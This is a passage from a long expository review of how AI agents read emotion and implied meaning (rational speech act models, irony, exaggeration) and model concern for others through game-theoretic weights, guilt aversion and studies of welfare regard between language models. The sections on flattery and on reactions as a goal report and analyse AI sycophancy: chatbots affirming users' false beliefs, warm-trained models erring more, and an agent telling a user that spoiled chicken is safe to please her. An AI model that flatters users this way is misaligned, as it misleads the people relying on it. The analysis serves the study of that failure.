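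A model may score low for reasons even when it has them, because Li and colleagues measured how closely its explanation resembled a reference text and counted a missing explanation as zero. A model that gave short answers would therefore do badly regardless of what it had understood. Their own model scored highest on both measures, at about 71, but they had trained it on explanations produced in the same way as the reference texts.

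In both studies, the models were worse at judging accountability, meaning who was responsible for what happened, than simpler aspects of the situation. In Li's test, GPT-5.2 scored 70 for describing how agitated a person was, but 53 for accountability. This matters for cooperation because in Terada's model, regret and anger are both forms of dissatisfaction and differ in who is to blame. An assistant that mistook a client's regret over missing a deadline for anger might offer a refund when the client was about to apologise.

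## Emotion and the meaning of what is said

A client who writes "don't worry about it" may have forgiven the assistant or given up on it. Speech can be just as ambiguous. Suppose Ana asks the robot to put the pans in the bottom rack, and it replies that they would get cleaner on top. "Fine, do it your way," she says. If she says it lightly and goes back to her phone, she is giving permission. If her voice is flat and she pauses after "fine", she probably still wants the pans at the bottom and is tired of arguing. If the robot considered only her words, it would put the pans on top in both cases.

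The robot can't detect sarcasm just by learning what it sounds like. *Irony* describes several researchers' view that there is no identifiable ironic tone of voice, and that speakers mark irony only by contrast, for example with the context. The robot can learn more from a flat "fine" if Ana usually sounds cheerful than if she always sounds flat.

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means. If Ben asks how the soup is and Ana answers "It's hot", she has only said something about its temperature. Ben assumes that she is trying to answer his question, wonders why she mentions nothing else, and concludes that she doesn't like the soup. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, and argued that listeners reach it by assuming that speakers cooperate and follow maxims such as being truthful and relevant.

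On Grice's account, when someone says "lovely weather" in a storm, the listener notices that this is blatantly untrue and infers that the speaker means the opposite. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, object that this account does not explain in detail how the listener gets from the maxims to that meaning, or why a sensible speaker would say the opposite of the truth.

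### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's idea into a calculation. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and ends with a second listener who reasons about the speaker.

Suppose Ben tells Ana, "I washed some of the plates." Before he speaks, she thinks it equally likely that he washed all of the plates or only some of them, and she assumes that he could say either "some" or "all". "Some" is also literally true if he washed every plate. The literal listener who hears "some" therefore gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, but would be certain that he washed every plate if he had said "all".

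The speaker prefers words that are likely to lead the literal listener to the intended meaning:

S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u) × exp(−C(u))

Here u is what the speaker says, m is the intended meaning, L₀ is the literal listener's probability for that meaning, and C(u) is the effort of saying u, which this example ignores. If Ben washed all the plates, the literal listener gives this meaning a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.5 after hearing "some", so Ben says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. If he washed only part of them, only "some" is true, so he always says it.

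The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S₁(u | m)

When Ana hears "some", she compares the probability that he would say it if there were still dirty plates, which is 1, with the probability that he would say it if he had washed them all, which is one-third. She becomes 75 per cent sure that there are still dirty plates. In effect, she reasons that if he had washed them all, he would probably have said so. This is inverse planning applied to his words instead of his movements across the kitchen.

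The basic model cannot handle exaggeration. The literal listener gives zero probability to any meaning that would make the words false, so the speaker never uses those words to convey that meaning, and the pragmatic listener never infers it.

### A kettle that cost ten thousand dollars

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, made two changes to solve this problem. First, they gave a meaning two parts: a fact s, such as a price, and the speaker's feeling about it, a. Second, they gave the speaker a goal g, which may be to convey the fact, the feeling or both. A speaker who wants to convey a feeling doesn't mind if the literal listener gets the fact wrong. The pragmatic listener does not know the goal and so adds up the possibilities:

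L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g)

The sum runs over the speaker's possible goals.

Suppose Ben says his new kettle cost $10,000. The calculation below uses invented figures, allows only three prices, and assumes he is equally likely to want to convey the price or his feeling about it.

| Price | Probability before Ben speaks | Probability that he would find it too expensive | Probability that he names this price to convey annoyance | Probability after he says "$10,000" |
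|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.900 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| $500 | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| $10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Someone who believed Ben literally would be wrong about the price but right that he thinks he paid too much, so "$10,000" is a good choice if he only wants to convey his annoyance. The fourth column shows how often he would choose each price for this purpose. Each entry is the third-column value divided by that column's total of 1.9.

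Ana compares the possible explanations. The weight for an annoyed Ben who paid $50 is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.53, or about 0.047. For $500 it is 0.099 × 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.042. If he really paid $10,000, he might say so for either purpose, so the weight is 0.001 × (1 + 0.53), or 0.0015. Dividing each weight by the total gives the last column. Ana concludes that the kettle almost certainly did not cost $10,000. She also becomes certain that Ben finds it too expensive, which she had thought 17 per cent likely before he spoke.

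Kao and colleagues tested a larger version, with ten prices, for kettles, watches and laptops. They asked 30 people how likely each price was and another 30 how likely a buyer would be to find it expensive. The model used these answers to predict how 120 other people would interpret remarks like Ben's. Its predictions correlated with their interpretations at 0.97, although the researchers had adjusted two of the model's settings to fit the same data. A version in which the speaker always wanted to convey the price took every remark literally.

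The full model also allows a speaker to be approximate and treats round numbers as easier to say, so it interprets "$1,000" more loosely than "$1,001", as people do.

In a second experiment, 160 people learned both what an item had cost and what the buyer said it had cost. For the same real price, they thought the buyer was more annoyed if he had exaggerated. The model's predictions correlated with these judgments at 0.78. People's answers were noisy, so even a perfect model could not have matched them exactly.

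### Irony and the feelings behind it

Exaggeration overstates the truth, whereas irony states its opposite. Kao and Goodman found that the kettle model could not explain why someone would call the weather terrible on a beautiful day. If a model treats feelings as only positive or negative, a happy speaker has no reason to use a negative word.

They therefore added arousal, which is how strong or excited a feeling is. Terrible and amazing weather both tend to provoke strong feelings. On a sunny day, "the weather is terrible" can convey that the speaker feels strongly, and the listener can see from the window that the feeling must be happy. With this addition, the model interpreted the remark as ironic.

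Kao and Goodman had 49 people rate nine photographs of weather, and 59 others interpret remarks made by someone looking at the same views. The model's predictions correlated with people's interpretations at 0.86 for what the speaker thought of the weather, 0.96 for whether the speaker's feeling was positive, and 0.66 for its arousal. But a version that ignored the remark and used only the photograph still reached 0.79, 0.84 and 0.49. Much of the fit therefore came from information about the weather.

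The model also leaves out that people often use irony to echo an earlier claim or hope that turned out to be false. If Ben promised sunshine for the picnic and Ana says "lovely weather" in the rain, she is probably also teasing him about his forecast, but the model has no record of what Ben said.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)2*, question whether a listener needs to model feelings. A teacher who ironically calls a pupil "really sharp" might be frustrated, joking or using a stock phrase, and it is hard to list such motives in advance. Their model instead infers which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as irony, exaggeration or understatement. Its average error was 0.047 on the kettle data, compared with 0.044 for the earlier model, and 0.123 on the weather data, compared with 0.128.

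The two approaches therefore predict the intended price or weather about equally well. However, the newer model had an advantage in predicting the intended weather, because the researchers trained part of it on people's interpretations and used participants' own ratings of how ironic each remark was. More importantly for a cooperative agent, these comparisons cover only the price or the weather, not how the speaker feels. If Ana says that the robot takes a hundred years to empty the dishwasher, the robot could correctly infer that she means about ten minutes but miss that she wants it to hurry up.

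### Language models and implied meaning

In early tests on exaggeration, language models had the right background knowledge but used it poorly. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 the questions about kettles, watches and laptops. The models' estimates of ordinary prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, but their interpretations of what a buyer meant correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53, mostly because the models took exaggerations too literally.

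Showing the models one worked example of rational speech act reasoning raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.37 to 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but hardly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only ordinary prices, worked about as well as the full example, so the gains are weak evidence that the models carried out the whole calculation.

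Newer models do better on simpler questions. Tong and colleagues found that models scored near the maximum on their multiple-choice tests of non-literal language, but choosing the right meaning from four options is easier than judging how likely each of several prices is.

Telling a model to look for hidden meanings can also make it find them where there are none. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave a small model, Mistral 7B, short scenes with four possible interpretations. When the model considered irony explicitly, the probability it gave the correct meaning rose from 0.48 to above 0.8 on ironic scenes, but fell from 0.95 to 0.77 or lower on scenes where the speaker was sincere. A robot with this fault would keep asking Ana what was wrong after she said "fine" and meant it.

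*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found a similar trade-off after adding Grice's theory to the prompt. Scores on irony rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for one small model, from 0.47 to 0.70 for another and from 0.40 to 0.55 for a third. All three models scored between 0.02 and 0.11 lower on questions about deceit. This may be because Grice's theory assumes that speakers cooperate, which is a poor starting point for understanding someone who is lying.

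### Learning from people's reactions

People often react to what a machine does without meaning to tell it anything, as when they scowl at a robot vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) tested whether an agent could learn a task from such reactions. First, a program learns how people's reactions relate to known successes and failures. An agent then uses what the program learned to work out what people want in a task where nobody has told it.

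In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers wanted natural expressions rather than deliberate signals, so they told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

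Before building the program, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the viewers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random guessing, they scored 0.21 on average. Only one did clearly better than chance, scoring 0.57. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the researchers had trouble using it.

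The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate, from facial movements and head motion, which of the three events had just happened. It received a few moments of video from before and after each event, because people sometimes anticipate an event or react late. On new recordings of the same 17 people, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance.

Next, ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. After each reaction, it updated its estimates of what the objects were worth and followed the best plan for the most probable values. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that moved at random. In seven, it ended up favouring values that lead to the best possible driving.

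Cui and colleagues tested whether this carried over to a different task. They had 14 of the original viewers watch a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin but sometimes binned the wrong object or nothing at all. A network trained only on reactions to the taxi scored how positive the viewers looked. The researchers averaged these scores across viewers to rank eight robot performances, and their ranking correlated at 0.70 with the correct one.

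This evidence is encouraging but limited. The robot test used people whose faces the network had been trained on, and it pooled the reactions of several viewers, whereas a household robot may have only Ana's reactions. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, so they rarely frowned about anything else.

*AToM-Bot* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) used expressions to guess what someone needs before they ask. The robot gave a picture of a person and the surrounding room to GPT-4V, a model that accepts images. It prompted the model to infer the person's physical and mental state, then find a task the robot could do to help. For someone working at a computer with an empty cup, the robot might fetch a drink.

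A group of 118 people rated how well the robot had identified the need in 16 everyday scenes, and the average rating was 6.2 out of 7. But the researchers had chosen scenes in which the need could be seen in a single picture, without knowing the person. Someone who looks tired at a desk may want tea, a blanket or to be left alone, and only the wish to be left alone would be hard to see in a photograph.

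### A reaction as evidence and as a goal

The taxi used smiles and grimaces to estimate what the objects were worth, then tried to earn points. It was not rewarded for making anyone smile. Cui and colleagues mention a different system, by Zadok and colleagues, that predicted how likely people were to smile during a task and steered an agent towards behaviour that made a smile more likely. This helped the agent explore. But an assistant whose general goal is to make people smile can behave very differently from one that tries to work out what they want.

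The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let r be a person's reaction, w what they want and a an action the agent could take. An agent that treats the reaction as evidence chooses the action that maximises

Σ P(w | r) × U(a, w)

where U(a, w) is how good the action would be for someone who wants w, and the sum runs over the possible wants. An agent that treats a pleasant reaction as its goal maximises

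Σ P(r | a) × V(r)

where V(r) is how pleasant the reaction is, and the sum runs over possible reactions. In the first formula, the reaction has already happened and helps the agent learn what the person wants. In the second, it is something for the agent to bring about, and what the person wants does not appear at all.

Often the two agents would do the same thing. If Ana frowns when the robot puts the blue plate in the dishwasher, leaving the plate out both gives her what she wants and stops the frown. The agents would behave differently when they could please her without giving her what she wants.

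Suppose a user left some chicken on the counter overnight and asks whether she can still eat it. Suppose also that saying yes has a 90 per cent chance of pleasing her, and telling her to throw it away has a 20 per cent chance. An agent that aims for a pleasant reaction will say yes. An agent that treats her reaction as evidence will tell her to throw the chicken away, infer from her disappointment that she was counting on it for lunch, and suggest an omelette instead.

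A developer can go, without noticing, from treating a user's pleasure as evidence to making it the goal. Suppose Ana is pleased by 80 per cent of an assistant's correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Her pleasure is then useful evidence that an answer is correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so a developer might train the assistant to please her. If the assistant learns to flatter her so well that she likes 85 per cent of its wrong answers and still 80 per cent of its correct ones, a wrong answer is slightly more likely to please her than a correct one. Using a simulated user's mood as the reward would carry the same risk if the simulated user responded well to flattery.

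### Flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in the journal *Science* which found that chatbots were on average 49 per cent more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view. This figure is relative, so if people took the user's side in 40 out of 100 disputes, chatbots would take it in about 60.

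Participants in the study preferred flattering chatbots to more candid ones, even when the flattering ones gave them bad advice. After receiving such advice about their relationships, they were also more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. An assistant that aims to please one person can therefore make it harder for that person to cooperate with others. A developer who trains an assistant by rewarding whatever users like will also reward flattery.

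In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, cite this reversal as a sign that the problem already affects deployed systems. Their experiments suggest that a model can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for pleasing users.

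Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in the style of a caring friend while keeping all the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Training on the warmer replies raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

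The increase depended on what else the user wrote. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| The user's message | Additional errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

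The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points. Announcing the version published in *Nature*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots were up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate false beliefs. The average of 7.4 points is a better guide to the typical effect than these larger figures, although the errors could still be serious. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer model might describe it as an interesting response.

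To test whether any additional training would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in error rates. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, though by less and not as consistently.

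These controls are good evidence that this kind of warmth caused the errors, but they don't show that every kind would. The instructions for rewriting the replies included validating the user's feelings, and the models may have learned to validate beliefs too. A doctor can be kind to a frightened patient without agreeing with the patient's self-diagnosis. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. They add that their questions had clear answers, so the problem could be worse in therapy or personal advice, where mistakes are harder to detect.

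The same distinction between evidence and goal suggests how a better-trained assistant should respond to emotion. If a user writes that she is having a terrible day and thinks the capital of France is London, her sadness is a good reason to correct her gently, but it is not evidence about what the capital is.

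## Empathic concern: giving weight to what others want

An assistant can know exactly why a user is sad and still have no reason to treat her well. Similarly, a confidence trickster who befriends a lonely widower knows that the man misses company, thinks a certain investment is safe and gets nervous when anyone mentions lawyers. The trickster tracks the widower's beliefs, predicts his actions and reads his face, and uses this to empty his bank account.

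Ana's neighbour Tom has the opposite problem. He feeds her cat while she is away, and he thinks she would like to come home to a tidy desk, so he stacks her papers, which she had laid out in the order she needed them. Tom wants to please her but is wrong about what she wants.

If someone tells Tom about the papers, he will leave the desk alone next time. Learning that the widower is saving for his granddaughter's operation would help the trickster understand his victim better, but he would probably use it to sell to him, by mentioning hospital bills in his next pitch.

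The trickster exploits the widower because he gains from it, and he doesn't have to wish him any harm. He would leave the widower alone if that benefited him more. If he had nothing to gain either way, he would ignore what the widower wanted.

Some robots are designed to start out in Tom's position. Albarracin and colleagues cite earlier work on robots that share a person's goals by definition but have to infer what those goals are. Until such a robot has learned enough about the person's goals, it may well tidy the desk.

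### A weight on the other's payoff

The simplest way to build concern for another into an agent's goals is to add a share of the other's payoff to its own:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

The agent tries to make U as large as possible. The weight w expresses more simply the angle in Terada's model of social value orientation. It is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent with equal concern for the other, and negative for one with ill will. The trickster's w is 0. Tom's is positive, but he multiplies it by a mistaken estimate of Ana's payoff.

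In the prisoner's dilemma from the background section, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight of w and knows that B will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w to A, and defecting is worth 5 + 0w, so cooperating is better if w is more than 2/3.

If A knows that B will defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better when w exceeds 1/4. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A at three values of w.

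| Outcome | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because if B defects, A gives up only 1 point by cooperating and B gains 4. If B cooperates, A gives up 2 points and B gains only 3.

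An agent with w at 0.5 therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. When two such agents meet, their moderate concern for each other takes them out of mutual defection, but it doesn't make mutual cooperation stable.

If A is unsure what B will do, let p be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating costs A an average of 1 + p points and gives B an average of 4 − p, so A should cooperate if

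w > (1 + p) / (4 − p)

At p = 0.5, A cooperates only if w exceeds about 0.43. This threshold rises with p, so A needs more concern to cooperate when it is surer that B will.

Once w is above 2/3, A cooperates whatever B does. A selfish B can then defect in every round and get 5 each time while A gets 0. Better predictions don't protect A, because it prefers to cooperate even when it knows B will defect. With w at 1, for example, A values cooperating at 5 and defecting at only 2. B also has no reason to change, because A will keep cooperating regardless.

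This matters more when an agent acts for somebody else. An assistant that negotiates for Ana and gives a stranger's payoff the same weight as hers will give away too much of her money. One remedy is to let the weight depend on the agent's estimate of what kind of partner it has, but the formula above does not allow for that.

### An active-inference model of concern

The agents that Albarracin and colleagues built for this game also put a weight on the other's payoff. The researchers call it an empathy parameter, λ, and scale it differently:

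U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Their λ runs from 0 to 1 and equals w / (1 + w). An agent with λ at 0 considers only its own payoff, one with λ at 0.5 weighs both equally, and one with λ at 1 considers only its partner's. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become 0.2 and 0.4. (In active inference, agents minimise a quantity called expected free energy, but here each player's share of it is just the expected payoff with a minus sign.)

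The agent knows its partner's payoffs but has to infer how much the partner cares about others. As the background section described, it keeps many candidate descriptions of the partner and reweights them after each move. Each candidate predicts the partner's move with this formula:

P(cooperate) = σ(β × (α + ρf + 5λⱼ − p − 1))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Here α is the partner's general inclination to cooperate, ρ is its tendency to reciprocate, β is its reliability and λⱼ is its concern for others. The variable f is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p is how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. Until the candidates agree on a prediction, the agent relies partly on the simpler assumption that the partner maximises its own payoff.

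Suppose β is 1 and p is 0.5. A partner with a λⱼ of 0.6 and no other inclination to cooperate will cooperate 82 per cent of the time. So will a partner with no concern but a ρ of 3, as long as the agent keeps cooperating. The agent can tell them apart by defecting once. If p stays the same, the caring partner will still cooperate 82 per cent of the time, while the reciprocating partner will cooperate only 1 per cent of the time.

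No such test can separate concern from habit in this model. A partner with α at 3 and no concern has the same probability of cooperating in every round as the caring partner, because the formula adds α and 5λⱼ. In one simulation, the agent's estimate of α became strongly positive with a partner whose λⱼ was 0.7 and negative with a partner whose λⱼ was 0.1. The agent had learned to predict both partners, but it attributed at least some of the difference in their concern to habit. To tell the two apart, it would have to observe its partner outside this game.

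The researchers then gave both players the same λ and averaged the results of 20 runs of 100 rounds each. The table shows how often both players cooperated with and without inferring each other's character.

| λ of both agents | With inference | Without inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Cooperation rises steeply around a weight of 0.4, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. The rise is not a sudden jump because the agents sometimes choose the worse move. Inferring the partner's character helps near the threshold, but has almost no effect once both agents give enough weight to what the other wants.

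To separate prediction from concern, Albarracin and colleagues compared agents that were equally able to infer their partner's character but had different values of λ. Pairs with λ at 0 never cooperated with each other, while pairs with λ at 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. The thresholds already imply this result, because these agents planned only one round ahead and a selfish player always gains by defecting in a single round. The simulation therefore illustrates the distinction but is not independent evidence for it.

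Planning further ahead can make up for weak concern. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it considered only the current round and 95 per cent when it considered two. But when both agents had λ = 0.4 and one of them planned three rounds ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 53 to 46 per cent. The planning agent's partner hardly responded to earlier moves, so cooperating now did little to make it cooperate later.

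An agent with λ at 0.6 was exploited as badly as expected from the arithmetic. It cooperated in nearly every round with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly. It earned 0 per round, while the partner earned 5.

Mistaken beliefs can increase cooperation. In a simplified version of the model, in which agents made a fixed assumption about their partner, mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 was 78 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent in the table. The formula gives the higher figure if β is 4 and each agent expects the other to defect. Expecting defection lowers the threshold to 0.2, so two agents that each wrongly think the other is selfish will usually cooperate.

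Albarracin and colleagues also tried negative weights, which made agents value their partner's losses. These agents defected in every round, and purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds, so someone who saw only their moves could not tell malice from indifference.

### Guilt as the cost of disappointing someone

A weight on payoffs ignores what the other person was expecting. If Ben has cooked dinner for two and Ana doesn't come, he is worse off than if he had never expected her, even if he eats the same meal. An earlier model makes an agent sensitive to such expectations. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted a penalty whenever an agent's partner got less than the agent believed the partner expected:

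U = own payoff − θ × max(0, e − other's payoff)

Here e is the payoff that the agent thinks its partner expects, and θ is how sensitive the agent is to guilt. To estimate e, the agent needs beliefs about what its partner will do and what its partner thinks the agent will do. This kind of guilt therefore requires the nested beliefs described in the section on perspective-taking.

Nguyen and colleagues used the Stag Hunt. In one version, two hunters get 4 each if they catch the stag together and 2 each if both catch hares. If only one goes for a hare, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose Ana believes that Ben will go for a hare and expects to get 3. If she hunts the stag, she gets 0 but feels no guilt, because Ben gets his 3. If she also goes for a hare, she gets 2, but Ben gets 1 less than he expected, so guilt lowers the value of her choice to 2 − θ. If θ is more than 2, she will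 hunt the stag even though she expects to fail.

She would also hunt the stag if she thought Ben would, because 4 is the highest payoff in the game. If both hunters are this sensitive to guilt and each thinks the other expects 3, they will no longer settle for hares. But if each thinks the other expects only 2, hunting hares disappoints nobody, and they can keep doing it. Guilt leads agents to cooperate only if they believe others expect something better from them.

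The simulations show the same dependence on beliefs. Agents that felt guilt and updated their beliefs about each other's expectations cooperated more than agents that felt guilt but did not update them. The difference was largest when the agents started out unlikely to cooperate. In a version played on a four-by-four grid, selfish learners that started near the hares soon settled for hunting them, whereas those that felt guilt learned to hunt the stag together.

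These results show that the mechanism can work under favourable conditions. In one experiment θ was 200, so an agent lost 200 points for each point of disappointment, in a game with a top payoff of 40. After each round, the agents also learned for certain whether each of them had cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, both players already do best when they both cooperate, so guilt only has to help them reach that outcome.

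In the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of guilt would offer some protection against exploitation. Suppose B defects and A believes that B expects only 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A can then defect without guilt, however high θ is. But if B convinces A that he expects 3, A will feel guilty about defecting and cooperate if θ exceeds 1/2. Guilt also gives A no reason to do more than B expects. If Ana expects the robot to do the dishes and nothing else, guilt won't make it warn her that she is out of milk.

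### Empathy for someone who has defected

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson defines empathic concern as an emotion, such as sympathy or tenderness, felt for someone in need. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that this emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. The weight w represents only the motive, not whether the agent feels anything.

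*Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma* (Batson and Moran, 1999) brought this idea into game theory. Batson and Moran had 60 women play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and varied how much empathy the women felt for the other player.

Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, used a harder test, in which participants learned before choosing that the other person had already defected. Those led to feel empathy still cooperated more than the rest.

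This is better evidence of concern than ordinary cooperation. Someone who cooperates before knowing the other's move may hope the other will cooperate too, and someone who expects more rounds may hope to benefit later. Neither explanation applies here. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because with the payoffs used above, a weight of only 1/4 makes cooperating with a known defector worthwhile.

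A participant might still have cooperated to feel good about herself or to please the researchers. Batson, Ahmad and Lishner (2009), in *Empathy and altruism*, distinguish helping, which is behaviour that benefits someone, from altruism, which is wanting the other's welfare as an ultimate goal. If the ultimate goal is to benefit oneself, the motive is egoistic even if the act helps someone else. A single choice in a game can't show which motive a participant had. Batson thinks 35 years of experiments give the empathy-altruism hypothesis strong support overall, though he is its best-known advocate.

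The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that empathy is a poor guide even when it is sincere, because it is partial and innumerate. People feel more for those who are close or similar to them, and one suffering child can move them more than a report about thousands.

Batson's own research gives some support to the charge of partiality. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, report that concern for one person can threaten the collective good in a social dilemma, sometimes more than self-interest does. This may be because people who would be ashamed to take from the group for themselves feel justified in taking for a friend. In some other experiments, however, people gave more to the person they felt concern for without leaving the group worse off.

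The charge of partiality can apply to an agent that adds up weighted payoffs, but the charge of innumeracy doesn't. Suppose the agent can spend an hour on something worth 10 to one person or on something worth 2 to each of eight others. If it gives the first person a weight of 1 and the others 0.5 each, the weighted totals are 10 and 8, so it will choose the first option. If everyone had a weight of 1, the totals would be 10 and 16, and it would choose the second. Even with the unequal weights, the agent takes the number of people into account, because having sixteen others instead of eight would double the second option's total.

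Bloom mainly objects to feeling what others feel, and he recommends a more detached compassion. His objection is therefore a reason to choose carefully how much weight to give to what others want, rather than to set all the weights to zero.

### Apparent concern between language models

Nobody sets a weight like w directly in a language model, so researchers have to look for signs of one in its behaviour. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests whether models have welfare regard for each other, which it defines as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another, for the other's own sake. The study does not try to settle the disputed question of whether language models have any welfare.

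The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In seven settings, each model could help another agent, which in most settings was also a live model. The table shows how often each model helped in four of these settings, one of which had two measures.

| What the model did | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
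|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforted a subordinate after a reviewer insulted it | 69% | 16% | 45% | 1% | 34% |
| Comforted or praised a struggling peer | 15% | 5% | 22% | 0% | 30% |
| Offered to help that peer with its task | 3% | 3% | 29% | 0% | 12% |
| Gave another agent money for its purchases | 26% | 3% | 8% | 19% | 4% |
| Intervened when one agent insulted another | 68% | 24% | 62% | 97% | 56% |

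Two of the other settings also involved sharing resources. In one, a model could give up its places in a queue for computing time. Grok was the most willing to do this, followed by GPT. In the seventh setting, a user asked the model to design an experiment that might be bad for the AI system being tested, such as one that set it an impossible task. Claude raised the most concerns and added the most protections. For instance, it gave the other system a way to quit in 29 per cent of the experiments with impossible tasks, compared with 18 per cent for GPT and 2 per cent for Gemini.

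Across all settings, Claude showed welfare regard an average of 38 per cent of the time, and the other models between 27 and 32 per cent. The rates varied widely between settings. Grok, for example, almost never offered comfort but nearly always stepped in to stop an insult. Its scores of zero for the struggling peer are misleading, because it got stuck in a loop of posting status messages and hardly engaged with the peer.

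Across the settings, Claude was more generous with comfort than with material help, while the reverse was true of GPT. The models also preferred private support that required little of them. When a reviewer insulted a subordinate, they comforted the subordinate in 33 per cent of cases but filed a complaint about the reviewer in only 4 per cent. In 91 per cent of the cases with comfort, they also told the subordinate to ignore the insults, so the comfort may have been partly a way to keep it working.

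The researchers then studied Claude more closely. In one test, Claude had just enough time to finish its own task when another agent, working on a difficult proof, sent it a message. Claude could either reply or keep working. The researchers wrote five versions of the message and collected 150 decisions for each.

| Distress in the message | Claude replied |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Mild | 0% |
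| Moderate | 0.7% |
| High | 94.7% |
| Extreme | 100% |

The jump may partly reflect Claude responding to a greater need for help, rather than to distress alone. In the moderate message, the agent says that it is regrouping and that the proof is "just not clicking", whereas in the high one it says that it has been stuck for hours and doubts it can finish. An independent model rated the two messages as equally distressed. The test also counted any reply as helping, whether or not it would have been useful.

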